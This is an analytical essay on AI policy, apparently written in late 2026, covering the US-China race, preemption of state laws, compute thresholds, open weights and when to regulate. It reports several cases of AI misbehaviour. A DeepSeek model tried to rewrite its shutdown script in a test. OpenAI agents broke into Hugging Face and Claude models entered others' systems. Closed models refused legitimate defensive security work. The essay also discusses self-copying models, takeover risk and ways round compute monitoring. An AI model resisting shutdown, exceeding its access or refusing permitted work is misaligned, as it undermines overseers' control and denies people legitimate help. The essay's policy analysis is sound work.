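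One reply is that coming first is worth little if the winner cannot control what it has built. If Lifland's estimate of a 75% risk of takeover under Plan D is even roughly right, the country in front would most likely be the first to lose control. President Trump rejects the premise, saying in September that "the robots are not going to be taking over the world" (The Straits Times, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). People who disagree about the race often disagree about the risk of takeover too, and evidence about China will not resolve that second disagreement.

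Another reply is that China also restrains its companies. Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?*, a newsletter article from the early days of ChatGPT, noted that China's 2021 crackdown on its technology industry cut the companies' market value by about $1 trillion. But China's approval system for chatbots exempts research, so it does little to slow the development of stronger models.

### Products withheld from Europe

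Companies have delayed AI products in the European Union and blamed regulation. In June 2024 Apple said it would not release its Apple Intelligence features in the EU that year because of uncertainty about the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes the largest platforms open their systems to rivals. Apple argued that complying could force it to weaken users' privacy and security. The features reached European iPhones at the end of March 2025, five months after American ones.

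In July 2024, Meta said it would not release in the EU its upcoming Llama models that handle both images and text, because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. The main dispute was about data protection. Ireland's regulator had asked Meta to delay training its models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta launched its AI assistant in the EU in March 2025, about a year and a half after the US launch.

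Both companies also had other reasons to complain, since they were contesting European rules that affected much more than AI. Even if their explanations were honest, the laws they named were competition and data protection law, and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not begin until August 2025. These cases show that unclear rules can delay consumers' access by months, but they are weak evidence that safety rules drive frontier developers away.

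Companies' threats to leave a market over regulation have been less reliable evidence of its effects than delays. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in May 2023 that the company might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, but two days later he said it had no plans to leave.

The AI Act covers developers that sell in the EU wherever they are based, so a company could avoid it only by giving up the European market, not by moving its headquarters. A limit on training is easier to avoid by moving, because it applies where the training takes place. California, for example, could not stop a company from training its models in Tennessee. A federal limit would be harder to escape, because building a large data centre abroad takes time and the United States controls exports of the chips it would need.

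### How many months the American lead could cover

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of model capability. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones on this index by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the American lead at about 6.5 months (Heffernan, 2026, *United States vs China*). But in September Trump said the United States was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

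Stanford's 2026 AI Index, however, found that China had nearly caught up with the United States in performance, Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Fortune*. In March 2026 the best American model was about 2.7% ahead on Arena, a ranking based on which answers people prefer. But people can prefer the answers of a model that is not good at hacking, and an American and British assessment found that Kimi K3, the Chinese model released in July, was well behind the newest American models in cyber abilities. The estimates of six or seven months are more useful for deciding how long the United States can slow dangerous development without losing its lead.

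Those estimates compare released models, so they do not directly show how long China would need to catch up if American companies stopped. The AI Futures Project estimates that it would take about a year, and there is a plausible reason why it would take longer than the current gap suggests.

Chinese developers have trained their models partly on the answers of American models, a technique called distillation. American security agencies said in September that Chinese companies were doing this in "aggressive, malicious" ways, and China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and the technique common, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much training compute as China, which would imply a 13-month lead without distillation. Distillation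 recovers roughly half of that lead. If so, Chinese progress depends partly on American releases, and slower American progress would also slow China somewhat, contrary to the race argument's usual assumption that the rival keeps its speed.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images of cooling equipment and other evidence to estimate that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish report on Epoch AI's analysis, puts this at about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, a data centre in Tennessee. Huawei's site should grow by more than 70% by early 2028, but Colossus 2 will grow as well. China has plenty of electricity but is constrained by its chips. Nvidia's newest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing with the same amount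 of electricity.

A single site does not show how much computing power a whole country has. The Institute for Progress estimates that China has access to computing power equal to 4.6 million H100s, and that this will reach 8.8 million in 2027, according to the Russian trade publication ServerNews. The total includes smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad.

The United States could probably slow down for about six months, and perhaps for a year, before a Chinese developer took the lead. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that a larger lead would make American officials more willing to slow down. She asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and none had a clear answer. They also cited Chinese advantages that matter little at the frontier, such as researchers returning to China. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American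 institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Trump's position supports her view. He believes the lead is twice as long as most analysts estimate, but said in the same remarks that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes".

### Whether chip controls would add more months

Amodei wants tighter export controls so that American companies can slow down without losing their lead. The Institute for Progress's figures allow a rough estimate of how much this would help. A 16-fold advantage in compute is four doublings, so if each doubling lengthens the lead equally, each adds about three and a quarter months.

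The institute expects China to be renting the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s abroad by the end of 2027. Ending all of that rental would cut China's total computing power that year by about a third, or slightly more than half a doubling, and add just under two months to the lead. Completely ending the copying of models through distillation would add about six and a half months. The calculation uses total computing power as a stand-in for the share used in training, and neither measure would work completely. It still suggests that ending distillation would add more to the lead than closing the rental loophole.

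On 16 November the Commerce Department began to address the loophole by issuing a rule on Chinese developers' use of restricted chips in overseas data centres, as Lau and colleagues report. Chip sales to China are less settled. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. By May the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of them because it was trying to build its own.

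China's own chip production will not close the gap with the United States soon. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, and Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

Tighter controls on China's access to advanced chips could add a few months to a slowdown that the United States undertakes alone, but they could also make a joint slowdown harder to negotiate, and only a joint one could last for years. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that the obvious question for Beijing is what cooperation on safety looks like if the United States also restricts that access.

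### What Washington and Beijing have said and written

Trump rejected Amodei's proposal within a day, saying that the United States must keep its lead over China. His former AI adviser David Sacks told the companies to slow down on their own if their models scared them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". A company can pause alone without permission, but a joint slowdown could expose the companies to antitrust suits. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that rushed rules could give China an advantage, but he also wanted to meet industry leaders to agree on safeguards, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*.

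China's foreign ministry responded to the essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state newspaper *Global Times* called it a "Cold War playbook" because it combined a plea for safety with measures to hold China back. Beijing did not dismiss the danger itself, and the head of China's Ministry of State Security wrote an article calling for faster work on a system to prevent AI security risks.

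Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 September. That day Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, but Xi publicly asked that AI stay "always under human control", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026).

Both governments then published short texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The texts agree on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange by November, and on a communication channel for AI incidents. Neither quoted passage limits what either country may build or commits it to testing or inspections.

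In a speech on 10 November, quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said he expected the US and China to use the dialogue to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This could eventually help them agree on what counts as a dangerous test result, which they would need to do to set any shared limit on capability.

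Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has publicly explained how the agreement would work or be monitored. The two governments also seem to describe the meeting differently. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that Xi had asked for cooperation to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not ones that would "destroy trillions of dollars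 of value".

Unwritten understandings and new diplomatic channels can end quickly. In 2024 the US and Chinese governments held AI talks in Geneva, and Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of US president, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

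The incident channel could warn one country if the other loses control of a system. But no agreement so far lets the United States slow down for longer than its lead allows. That would take a commitment from China to slow down too, and a way to verify that it does.

### Federal and state law in the United States

People also cite the race with China in the dispute over whether the federal government or the states should regulate AI in the United States. Supporters of preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject, say that companies competing with China should not have to follow 50 different sets of rules. Opponents reply that Congress has passed no law on frontier AI, so for now preemption would remove the only binding American rules on it.

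In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. If the House version had become law, California could not have enforced its AI disclosure law, SB 53, until mid-2035.

In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order that directed agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws and told the Commerce Department to restrict some broadband funding for states that had them (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Governors from both parties objected, including Florida's Ron DeSantis, who said that "an executive order can't block states". SB 53 took effect on schedule less than a month later, and New York and Illinois still adopted their own laws.

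The administration had more success against a bill that had not yet passed. In February 2026 the White House wrote to a Utah Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a proposal by Republican lawmaker Doug Fiefia for public safety plans and incident reports. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia has since unseated a state senator and could try again in 2027.

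In late 2025, Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, proposed a compromise in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*. During a three-year "learning period", states could not pass new laws aimed at AI developers on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure or mental health. General laws, including consumer protection and the right to sue for harm, would still apply. In return, frontier developers would have to disclose how they test for and reduce serious risks, and this federal duty would outlast the learning period.

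Ball's proposal has a clear advantage over the state laws because it would identify frontier developers by their research spending, whereas the strictest state duties depend on revenue. Ball gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, which plans to sell nothing until it has built superintelligence and so might not reach the states' threshold before then. The proposal's weakness is that it relies on lawsuits for everything else, and a court can award damages only after the harm has happened.

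The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 also contained a three-year freeze on state AI laws. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that companies would use it to get state measures struck down in court. The draft's successor, the FRONTIER Act, originally would have barred state requirements on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which make up most of the existing frontier laws. By late November its sponsor, Lori Trahan, had changed it to let more protective state laws stand. Hashim and colleagues found that none of the three broad proposals before Congress in early December would override stronger state laws.

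The table shows how each approach would affect when binding rules apply. The entry for the Great American AI Act is based on the assumptions that the Act passes on 1 January 2027 and that its freeze covers existing laws.

| Approach | Effect on state laws | Effect on the date of binding rules |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium (2025) | Most become unenforceable | No state rules until mid-2035, and no federal rules in exchange |
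| Executive order (December 2025) | Lawsuits and loss of funding, but no repeal | Existing dates stand unless a court blocks a law |
| Ball's learning period | No new ones on four subjects for three years | Federal disclosure duties sooner, new state disclosure laws up to three years later |
| Great American AI Act draft | Three-year freeze | State rules return in January 2030, federal audits due from January 2028 |
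| FRONTIER Act, July version | Barred on transparency, audits and incidents | Only the federal dates count |
| FRONTIER Act, November version | Only weaker ones displaced | State dates stand until federal rules at least as strong apply |

If Congress had passed Ball's learning period on 1 January 2026 and it had covered audit laws, Illinois could not have adopted its law until January 2029. With the same 18 months of preparation, the first compulsory audits would have begun in July 2030, two and a half years later than now planned.

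A federal law that displaces state rules can also leave a gap. If the ban on state requirements takes effect when the President signs the bill, but federal duties don't apply until an agency writes the details, developers have fewer obligations in the meantime than they had before. The gap could last for years. Congress could avoid it by keeping each state requirement in force until officials can enforce the federal one that replaces it.

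Leaving stronger state laws in place removes most of this problem, but it may also make a federal law harder to pass, because relief from state rules was the main thing Congress could offer companies in return for accepting federal ones. Obernolte's absence from the revised FRONTIER Act also suggests this difficulty, and Trump, who wants a single national rule, could veto the bill. State laws would then keep their existing dates, but powers that no state law yet provides, such as approval before release, would be delayed.

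## What governments lose by waiting

Sometimes a government that adopts a rule late loses only the months it went without the rule. In other cases, waiting makes the rule weaker, more expensive or impossible to enforce. In a June 2026 paper, Barnett examined which developments would have this effect on rules that restrain frontier AI.

In his view, the option of restraint is preserved if major governments could still impose sufficient restrictions once they came to see further development as an unacceptable risk. His main concern is a "catastrophically dangerous" model, which he defines broadly as one that could cause a catastrophe itself, substantially help to build such a model, or be modified to do either. An AI that can automate AI research may therefore qualify even if it cannot hurt anyone directly.

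### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett describes 15 pathways in four groups and judges how hard it would be to reverse each one.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking hardware | Cheats defeat the monitoring equipment | Governments lose track of chips already sold, or of new production | |
| Compute thresholds | | Developers train across many small sites; limits on research fail | Algorithms improve; new methods need far less training compute |
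| Dangerous models | | | A developer trains one; the weights get out; a model spreads without human help |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody punishes violations | Society comes to depend on AI; power shifts between countries | |

These are Barnett's judgements, not measurements, but they follow a sensible pattern. A government that refuses inspectors today can reverse its decision and admit them next year. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite their deep distrust. But nobody can erase the world's knowledge of a better training method, or prove that no copy of a file remains.

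The pathways also make one another worse. Better algorithms are more dangerous if many untracked chips are available to run them. If states refuse inspections, limits on research may fail, and somebody may train a dangerous model in secret.

Barnett wants governments to require that new AI chips report their location and stop working if they cannot. The requirement would not cover chips made before it took effect, so each year of delay adds a year's production that officials must find in other ways. In March 2026, according to a CNN report that Barnett cites, a technology company's co-founder faced charges of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia AI chips to China, or about 83,000 chips at a hypothetical $30,000 each.

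### How compute thresholds wear out

By the estimates Barnett cites, the compute needed for a given ability falls 3- to 60-fold a year. If a dangerous ability requires 10²⁶ operations today, then after *t* years it requires

10²⁶ ÷ rᵗ

where *r* is the yearly factor. After two years, that is 10²⁶ ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵, at the low rate, and 10²⁶ ÷ 3,600, or about 2.8 × 10²², at the high rate.

The table shows what this means for inspectors, assuming that a chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and the training run lasts 116 days. The last column is hypothetical. It starts with ten sites that are large enough today and assumes ten times as many at a tenth of the size.

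| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after two years | Chips needed | Sites to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 10,000 | 10 |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1,100 | 90 |
| 10 times | 10²⁴ | 100 | 1,000 |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10²² | 3 | 36,000 |

A fixed legal threshold of 10²⁶ would miss the dangerous model in every row but the first. The EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ would miss it after about 25 months at the low rate and less than seven months at the high one. Each time officials lowered the threshold to keep up, they would also catch more harmless models and smaller companies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that monitoring must either expand over time or cover a large amount of compute from the start.

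The highest estimate comes from Barnett's own institute, and it is the least certain. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compared the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given score with the least training compute. One way of averaging the results gave 60 times a year, but the median was 16, and the paper's forecast for the next year was about 20, with a range from 2 to 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with a range from 2 to 50, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Three older estimates collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* are all between 3 and 4. The 10-times row is probably a better guide than the last row, and even at that rate, 100 chips would be enough to train a dangerous model after two years.

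MIRI's estimates measure the resources needed to match an ability that another model already has. The first model to reach a new ability will probably still need a very large site. Officials who watch only the largest sites therefore have a fair chance of noticing the first dangerous model, but little chance of noticing those that match it a year or two later.

The speed of the decline may also depend on whether governments act. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested where past gains came from. Few of the gains appeared in small training runs, because the most important methods work better with more compute. From these results, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that efficiency doubled about every seven months from 2017 to 2025, while training runs were growing, but would have doubled only about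 every 13 months if runs had stayed at a fixed, small size. At the slower rate, the dangerous model in the example would still need 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations after two years, two and a half times as much as at Barnett's low rate.

A cap on compute might therefore last longer if governments impose it before training runs grow further. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) adds to the case for this, because it finds that researchers also need compute to test new algorithms. However, Gundlach and colleagues' experiments were far smaller than today's training runs and did not count improvements in training data, which Epoch AI considers a major source of progress.

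Developers can also stay under a threshold without a better algorithm. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), adapting an existing model to a new purpose typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in its main training. Some developers are also learning to train without a large site. Barnett cites Covenant-72B, a 2026 project that trained a large language model over the internet on computers whose owners did not have to trust one another. He suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic from such training, though a skilled adversary might disguise it.

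### Released weights

Anthropic could withdraw Mythos and Fable in June 2026 because it controlled their weights. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Moonshot could not recall its open model Kimi K3 even if the Chinese government ordered it to. A later law could forbid companies from selling access to such a model, but it would hardly affect a copy on somebody's hard drive.

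Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor quoted in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, calls the safeguards on open models "effectively meaningless". In a test by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of cases with the provider's filters active and in 40% without them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The 40% figure is the relevant one for people who download a model, because they run it without the provider's filters.

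About a week after that evaluation, on 3 December, DeepSeek published a policy that requires separate approvals for a model's online use and for the publication of its weights. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes this as a framework with conditions for future releases. The distinction is sensible because DeepSeek can correct a mistake in its online service but not in published weights. Before publishing a model's weights, the company will compare the model with the strongest one that people can already download. This makes sense for a single decision, since a model no stronger than the existing ones adds little danger. But whenever any company releases a stronger model, it raises the level that the next release can match, and no government can lower it again.

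Keeping the weights private does not fully solve the problem. During training, developers spread copies across many chips and save intermediate versions. A company that had promised to delete a model could also extract the weights from its own secured hardware more easily than an outside thief could. Barnett therefore considers it much easier to prevent the training of a dangerous model than to contain one afterwards. For a model that could copy itself from server to server, he cites a RAND study of last resorts that might still fail, including shutting down the global internet and disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses.

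A general ban on publishing weights would also hinder cyber defenders. Hugging Face used open models to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents because leading closed models had misclassified its work as an attack and refused to help. In July more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. If Barnett is right that no existing model is catastrophically dangerous, governments have not yet lost the chance to keep such a model from being released. A government that is unsure whether the next model is dangerous has to settle that before the developer publishes the weights.

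### Dependence and lobbying

Rules also cause more disruption as more people come to rely on what they would restrict. An order like the one against Mythos and Fable would disrupt more work in a year if more companies had built products on the models by then. The same is true of restrictions on foreign models. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes Chinese developers as the global default for open models, partly because of their low prices. American software firms that now build on a Chinese model would have to rebuild their products if Congress banned it.

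Investors create a similar problem. They are paying for data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving, so a rule that slows improvement reduces the value of what they have already built. As they build more, they have more to lose from such a rule and will probably fight it harder.

AI companies already have considerable political influence. Barnett cites a February 2026 article in which the campaign group Public Citizen reported that one in four federal lobbyists now works on AI. He also mentions an AI-generated news site, apparently funded by an AI company, that attacked the industry's critics. He thinks the companies' leaders tend to believe in the benefits of advanced AI and will lobby against restraint, as they already do against milder rules.

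However, lobbying does not always succeed. The Senate rejected the ten-year ban on state AI laws, and after the incidents of 2026 Anthropic and many members of Congress shifted toward supporting stricter rules. Barnett considers lobbying one of the reversible pathways, and these events support his view. Dependence is the more lasting problem, because a hospital would still need a replacement for the software it uses even after opinions changed.

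### An economic model of caution

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) examines how fast society should adopt a powerful new technology that may turn out to be dangerous. In the model, every sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. A disaster may reveal serious harm from the new technology, and some sectors that have switched cannot then go back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming.

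It is best for a sector to use the new technology if

αN − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − α)N/(ρ − gₙ)]

The left side is the yearly gain from switching. N and O are the quality of the new and old technologies, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss. The bracket contains the loss from being stuck, with δ for the damage, gₒ and gₙ for the two growth rates, and ρ for the rate at which people discount the future. The right side multiplies this loss by the current belief that a disaster is coming (μ), the yearly rate at which it would arrive (λ), and the chance that the sector cannot switch back (η).

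In one illustration of this, a new technology has a 20% initial chance of causing a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Half the sectors that had switched would be stuck with the new technology, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and the old one at 2%, the economy should take about 40 years to fully adopt the new one. The formula implies that even the safest sector should wait about 18 years before switching. If nothing has gone wrong by year 20, the estimated chance of a disaster has fallen from 20% to about 8%.

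If the new technology grows at 3.8% instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth favors slower adoption for two reasons. Under the paper's assumptions, damage grows with capability, so a faster-growing technology also does more harm when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable compared with the next few years, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little.

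In this model, private companies switch too early because they bear only part of the damage. A uniform tax can delay all of them but cannot change the order in which they switch. If the sectors most dangerous to society are also the most eager to switch, the government can do better by barring those sectors until the risk has fallen and leaving the safe ones alone.

The result depends entirely on irreversibility. If every sector could switch back, η would be zero, the right side would disappear, and each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better. This formally supports Barnett's concern about changes that nobody can undo.

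Whether faster growth justifies faster adoption depends on the assumption about damage. The *Online Appendix* (2024) holds the damage constant as the technology improves. Under that assumption, faster growth justifies faster adoption, and adoption is much quicker overall. Faster growth also favours adoption if the damage is smaller than the technology's output, though a gradual start is still best. Acemoglu and Lensman add that faster adoption can be right if rules prevent misuse, and that early use in a few sectors could teach society how to use the technology safely.

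They argue that many feared harms from AI would grow with its capability, which is plausible for cyberattacks. But their model differs from frontier AI in important ways. It requires the new technology to grow more slowly than the discount rate, 4% in their example, so it cannot represent the explosive growth some people expect from recursive self-improvement. It also includes no rival country that could adopt the technology first. The number of sectors using the technology does not affect when the disaster happens, so caution limits the damage but cannot prevent the disaster. If AI developers could cause a catastrophe by training a single AI model, slow adoption by everybody else would not be enough. The model supports caution about irreversible steps, but its figures of 40 and 60 years are not a recommended schedule for AI.

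### An unknown deadline

Barnett admits that nobody can identify the point of no return. Researchers do not know how many untracked chips would be too many, and before training a model they do not know what it will be able to do. He concludes that governments should act early, because a clear signal may come too late.

The risk of waiting depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If a government has a 10% chance each year of losing the option to act, it has a 73% chance of still having that option after three years. If the yearly chance is 30%, only 34% remains. But an unknown deadline could justify acting early in any year, even when the danger is distant, and the deadline may already have passed. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) compares this to a pandemic, in which closing borders works far better before the disease has spread.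 The comparison supports early action, but it also implies that a drastic rule may no longer be justified once it comes too late. A government that cannot tell whether the deadline has passed has a better case for inexpensive preparations than for a halt.

Barnett works for MIRI, whose *Summary* (2026) of its own research concludes that humanity can avoid an unacceptable risk of catastrophe only by building an "off switch" for AI development and then probably using it. That is a reason for caution about his choice of estimates, such as the 60-fold one. But people who disagree with MIRI about a halt also see a need to prepare. Winter and Bullock oppose strict rules for now, but warn that building the capacity to govern takes so long that waiting for certainty may leave too little time. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* warns that restraint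 could concentrate power, give ground to authoritarian governments or provoke a backlash, but still recommends trying hard to keep the option available.

Barnett says his recommendations would cost relatively little today, which is probably true of most of them. Governments can count chips, share information about data centres and pay for research on monitoring without slowing any developer. His proposal to limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips would cost more. Universities and small companies would have to rent computing power from a few large firms, some of which also develop frontier models and could raise prices or refuse to serve a competitor. Governments could avoid much of this cost by registering small buyers' chips instead of restricting their sale, but the chips would then be in more places, so inspectors would need longer to gather them if a halt became necessary.

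## What goes wrong when rules come early

A government that regulates a technology early can easily change the technology's course, but it has to choose its rules before it knows what the technology will become or what harm it will do. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). By the time the harm is obvious, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and control has become "costly and slow". Collingridge gave the example of the motor car. In the early 1900s, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Rules written then would have dealt with dust and ignored exhaust fumes.

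Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions they can easily correct and to keep looking for signs that they were wrong, rather than rely on better forecasting. An early rule that a regulator can amend in a few months is therefore much less risky than one that 27 governments must agree to change.

### Dean Ball's case for waiting

California faced this dilemma in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill that the governor eventually vetoed. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and exceeded a compute threshold. According to Carnegie Endowment (2024), developers would have had to protect these models from unauthorised access and take "reasonable care" to avoid causing or enabling critical harm. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down.

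In Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation*, the policy analyst Dean Ball argued that the bill was premature because the risks were still speculative and clearer evidence would lead to a better bill, probably a federal one. Supporters replied that by then it would be too late. Ball answered that this could be true only if models suddenly became catastrophically dangerous, nobody controlled them properly, and governments did nothing for the 6 to 18 months this might take. He named four ways control could fail, two involving open models.

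| What Ball said supporters had to believe | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models jump from nearly harmless to catastrophic | Hacking skills rose quickly, but no model has caused a catastrophe on the scale the bill addressed |
| Somebody publishes the weights of such a model | No known case |
| A company controls its own model poorly | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Claude models got into three other organisations' systems |
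| A malicious group or state builds such a model | No known case |
| Governments remain indifferent | The US government restricted access to leading models in June 2026 |

Ball was right about the last point, that a frightened federal government would use powers it already had. In June 2026 it did so within days.

He wrongly expected the companies to control their models well because they could watch for customers who misused them, and he expected hackers to need tricks to get past the safeguards. But no customer was involved in the Hugging Face attack, and MacCarthy and Beier (2026) point out in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that the summer's incidents all happened before any outsider had access to the models.

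Ball's third condition is also too demanding. A government can pay close attention and still act too late, because passing a law takes time. Even SB 53, the fastest of the laws compared earlier, took 12 months, so a legislature that started work at the first warning could easily be too late for a danger that arrived six months later.

Waiting has not yet produced a better bill either. By December 2026 there was plenty of evidence, but Congress had only proposals. Meanwhile, the White House improvised. In *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), Ball called its June order a licensing system in practice and complained that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the administration. In another passage, which Willison (2026) quotes, he explains that delay is so expensive for developers because they have only a few months after a release to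 recover their costs before competitors catch up.

Supporters of SB 1047 think its veto set them back. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the bill would have moved state policy forward by about two years. That fits the dates, since the bill's audits would have begun in January 2026 and Illinois's begin in 2028. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face incident. This is plausible, because the bill's list of incidents included a model acting on its own without a user's request. But the incident also had to demonstrably raise the risk of a critical harm, which OpenAI could have disputed. A yearly audit also might not have found the flaw that let the agents out. Two members of Congress who had opposed the bill, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told the site they had no regrets.

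### Ball's later views

Soon after the veto, Ball told a Lawfare podcast that the bill's requirement to disclose safety plans had been a good idea. In September 2025 he told Wiblin that he had supported SB 53 because of the new abilities of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. He still worried that early rules are hard to reverse. A government might concentrate on rogue AI when the greater danger was a few companies with too much power, or it might create an agency that industries then used to protect jobs. His worry did not extend to transparency and whistleblower protection, which he thought would help in almost any future.

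By February 2026 Ball also wanted outside checks. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, he compared companies' safety reports to unaudited financial accounts and expected independent verification to be ready within a year or two. He still opposed binding safety standards because he doubted that officials could write good ones. He also thought California and New York had probably been right to drop their audit clauses, which did not establish who would be qualified to audit.

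Ball has since joined OpenAI, where he leads work on long-term strategy. In September 2026 he wrote that experts could no longer rule out dangerous behavior by frontier systems, or soon would be unable to, and he called for an end to the race between countries, according to the Brazilian report *'É hora de encerrar a corrida da IA', diz executivo da OpenAI* (Exame, 2026). But in *These Parchment Barriers*, written after six weeks at the company, he still describes the concentration of power as the largest long-run risk. If he is right, a 2024 law about mass-casualty disasters would have addressed the smaller problem, but California could still have addressed the larger one later.

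### The political cost of acting too soon

Anton Leicht, a researcher on AI policy, is more concerned with how early campaigns affect later ones. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argued that campaigners had wasted much of the attention that followed ChatGPT. Some had relied on vivid warnings about AI-designed pathogens, and lost credibility when evidence suggested that the current risk was limited. Early rules are also hard to defend because they impose paperwork at once, while their benefit is a disaster that does not happen. Opponents also came out of the fight over SB 1047 knowing who their allies were and which arguments worked best.

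Leicht would have used the time to build and protect institutions such as the AI safety institutes, which gain expertise without provoking much opposition. He acknowledged that his argument is weaker if dangerous abilities arrive suddenly, without smaller accidents first.

In 2026 the smaller accidents happened and lawmakers responded, much as he expected. Opposition was less of an obstacle than he feared. Technology companies lobbied more quietly against SB 53, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, although the bill was also much weaker. Building institutions without legal powers was easier than passing laws, but those institutions were also easy to weaken, as the American institute's loss of influence showed.

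In July 2025, Leicht made a separate, technical argument in *A Moving Target*, comparing early regulation to the defence of Singapore, where the British prepared for an attack from the sea and the Japanese came overland. He said that if the US government asked him for an ideal policy beyond a few good first steps, he could not give a strong answer, because he did not know how the most advanced systems would work. He supported transparency rules but thought it hard to rally politicians behind a tiny solution to an enormous problem. By the summer of 2026, in *Locked Down*, he expected the government to take control of frontier AI and was asking how to keep that power from becoming too concentrated.

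### Rules that technology overtook

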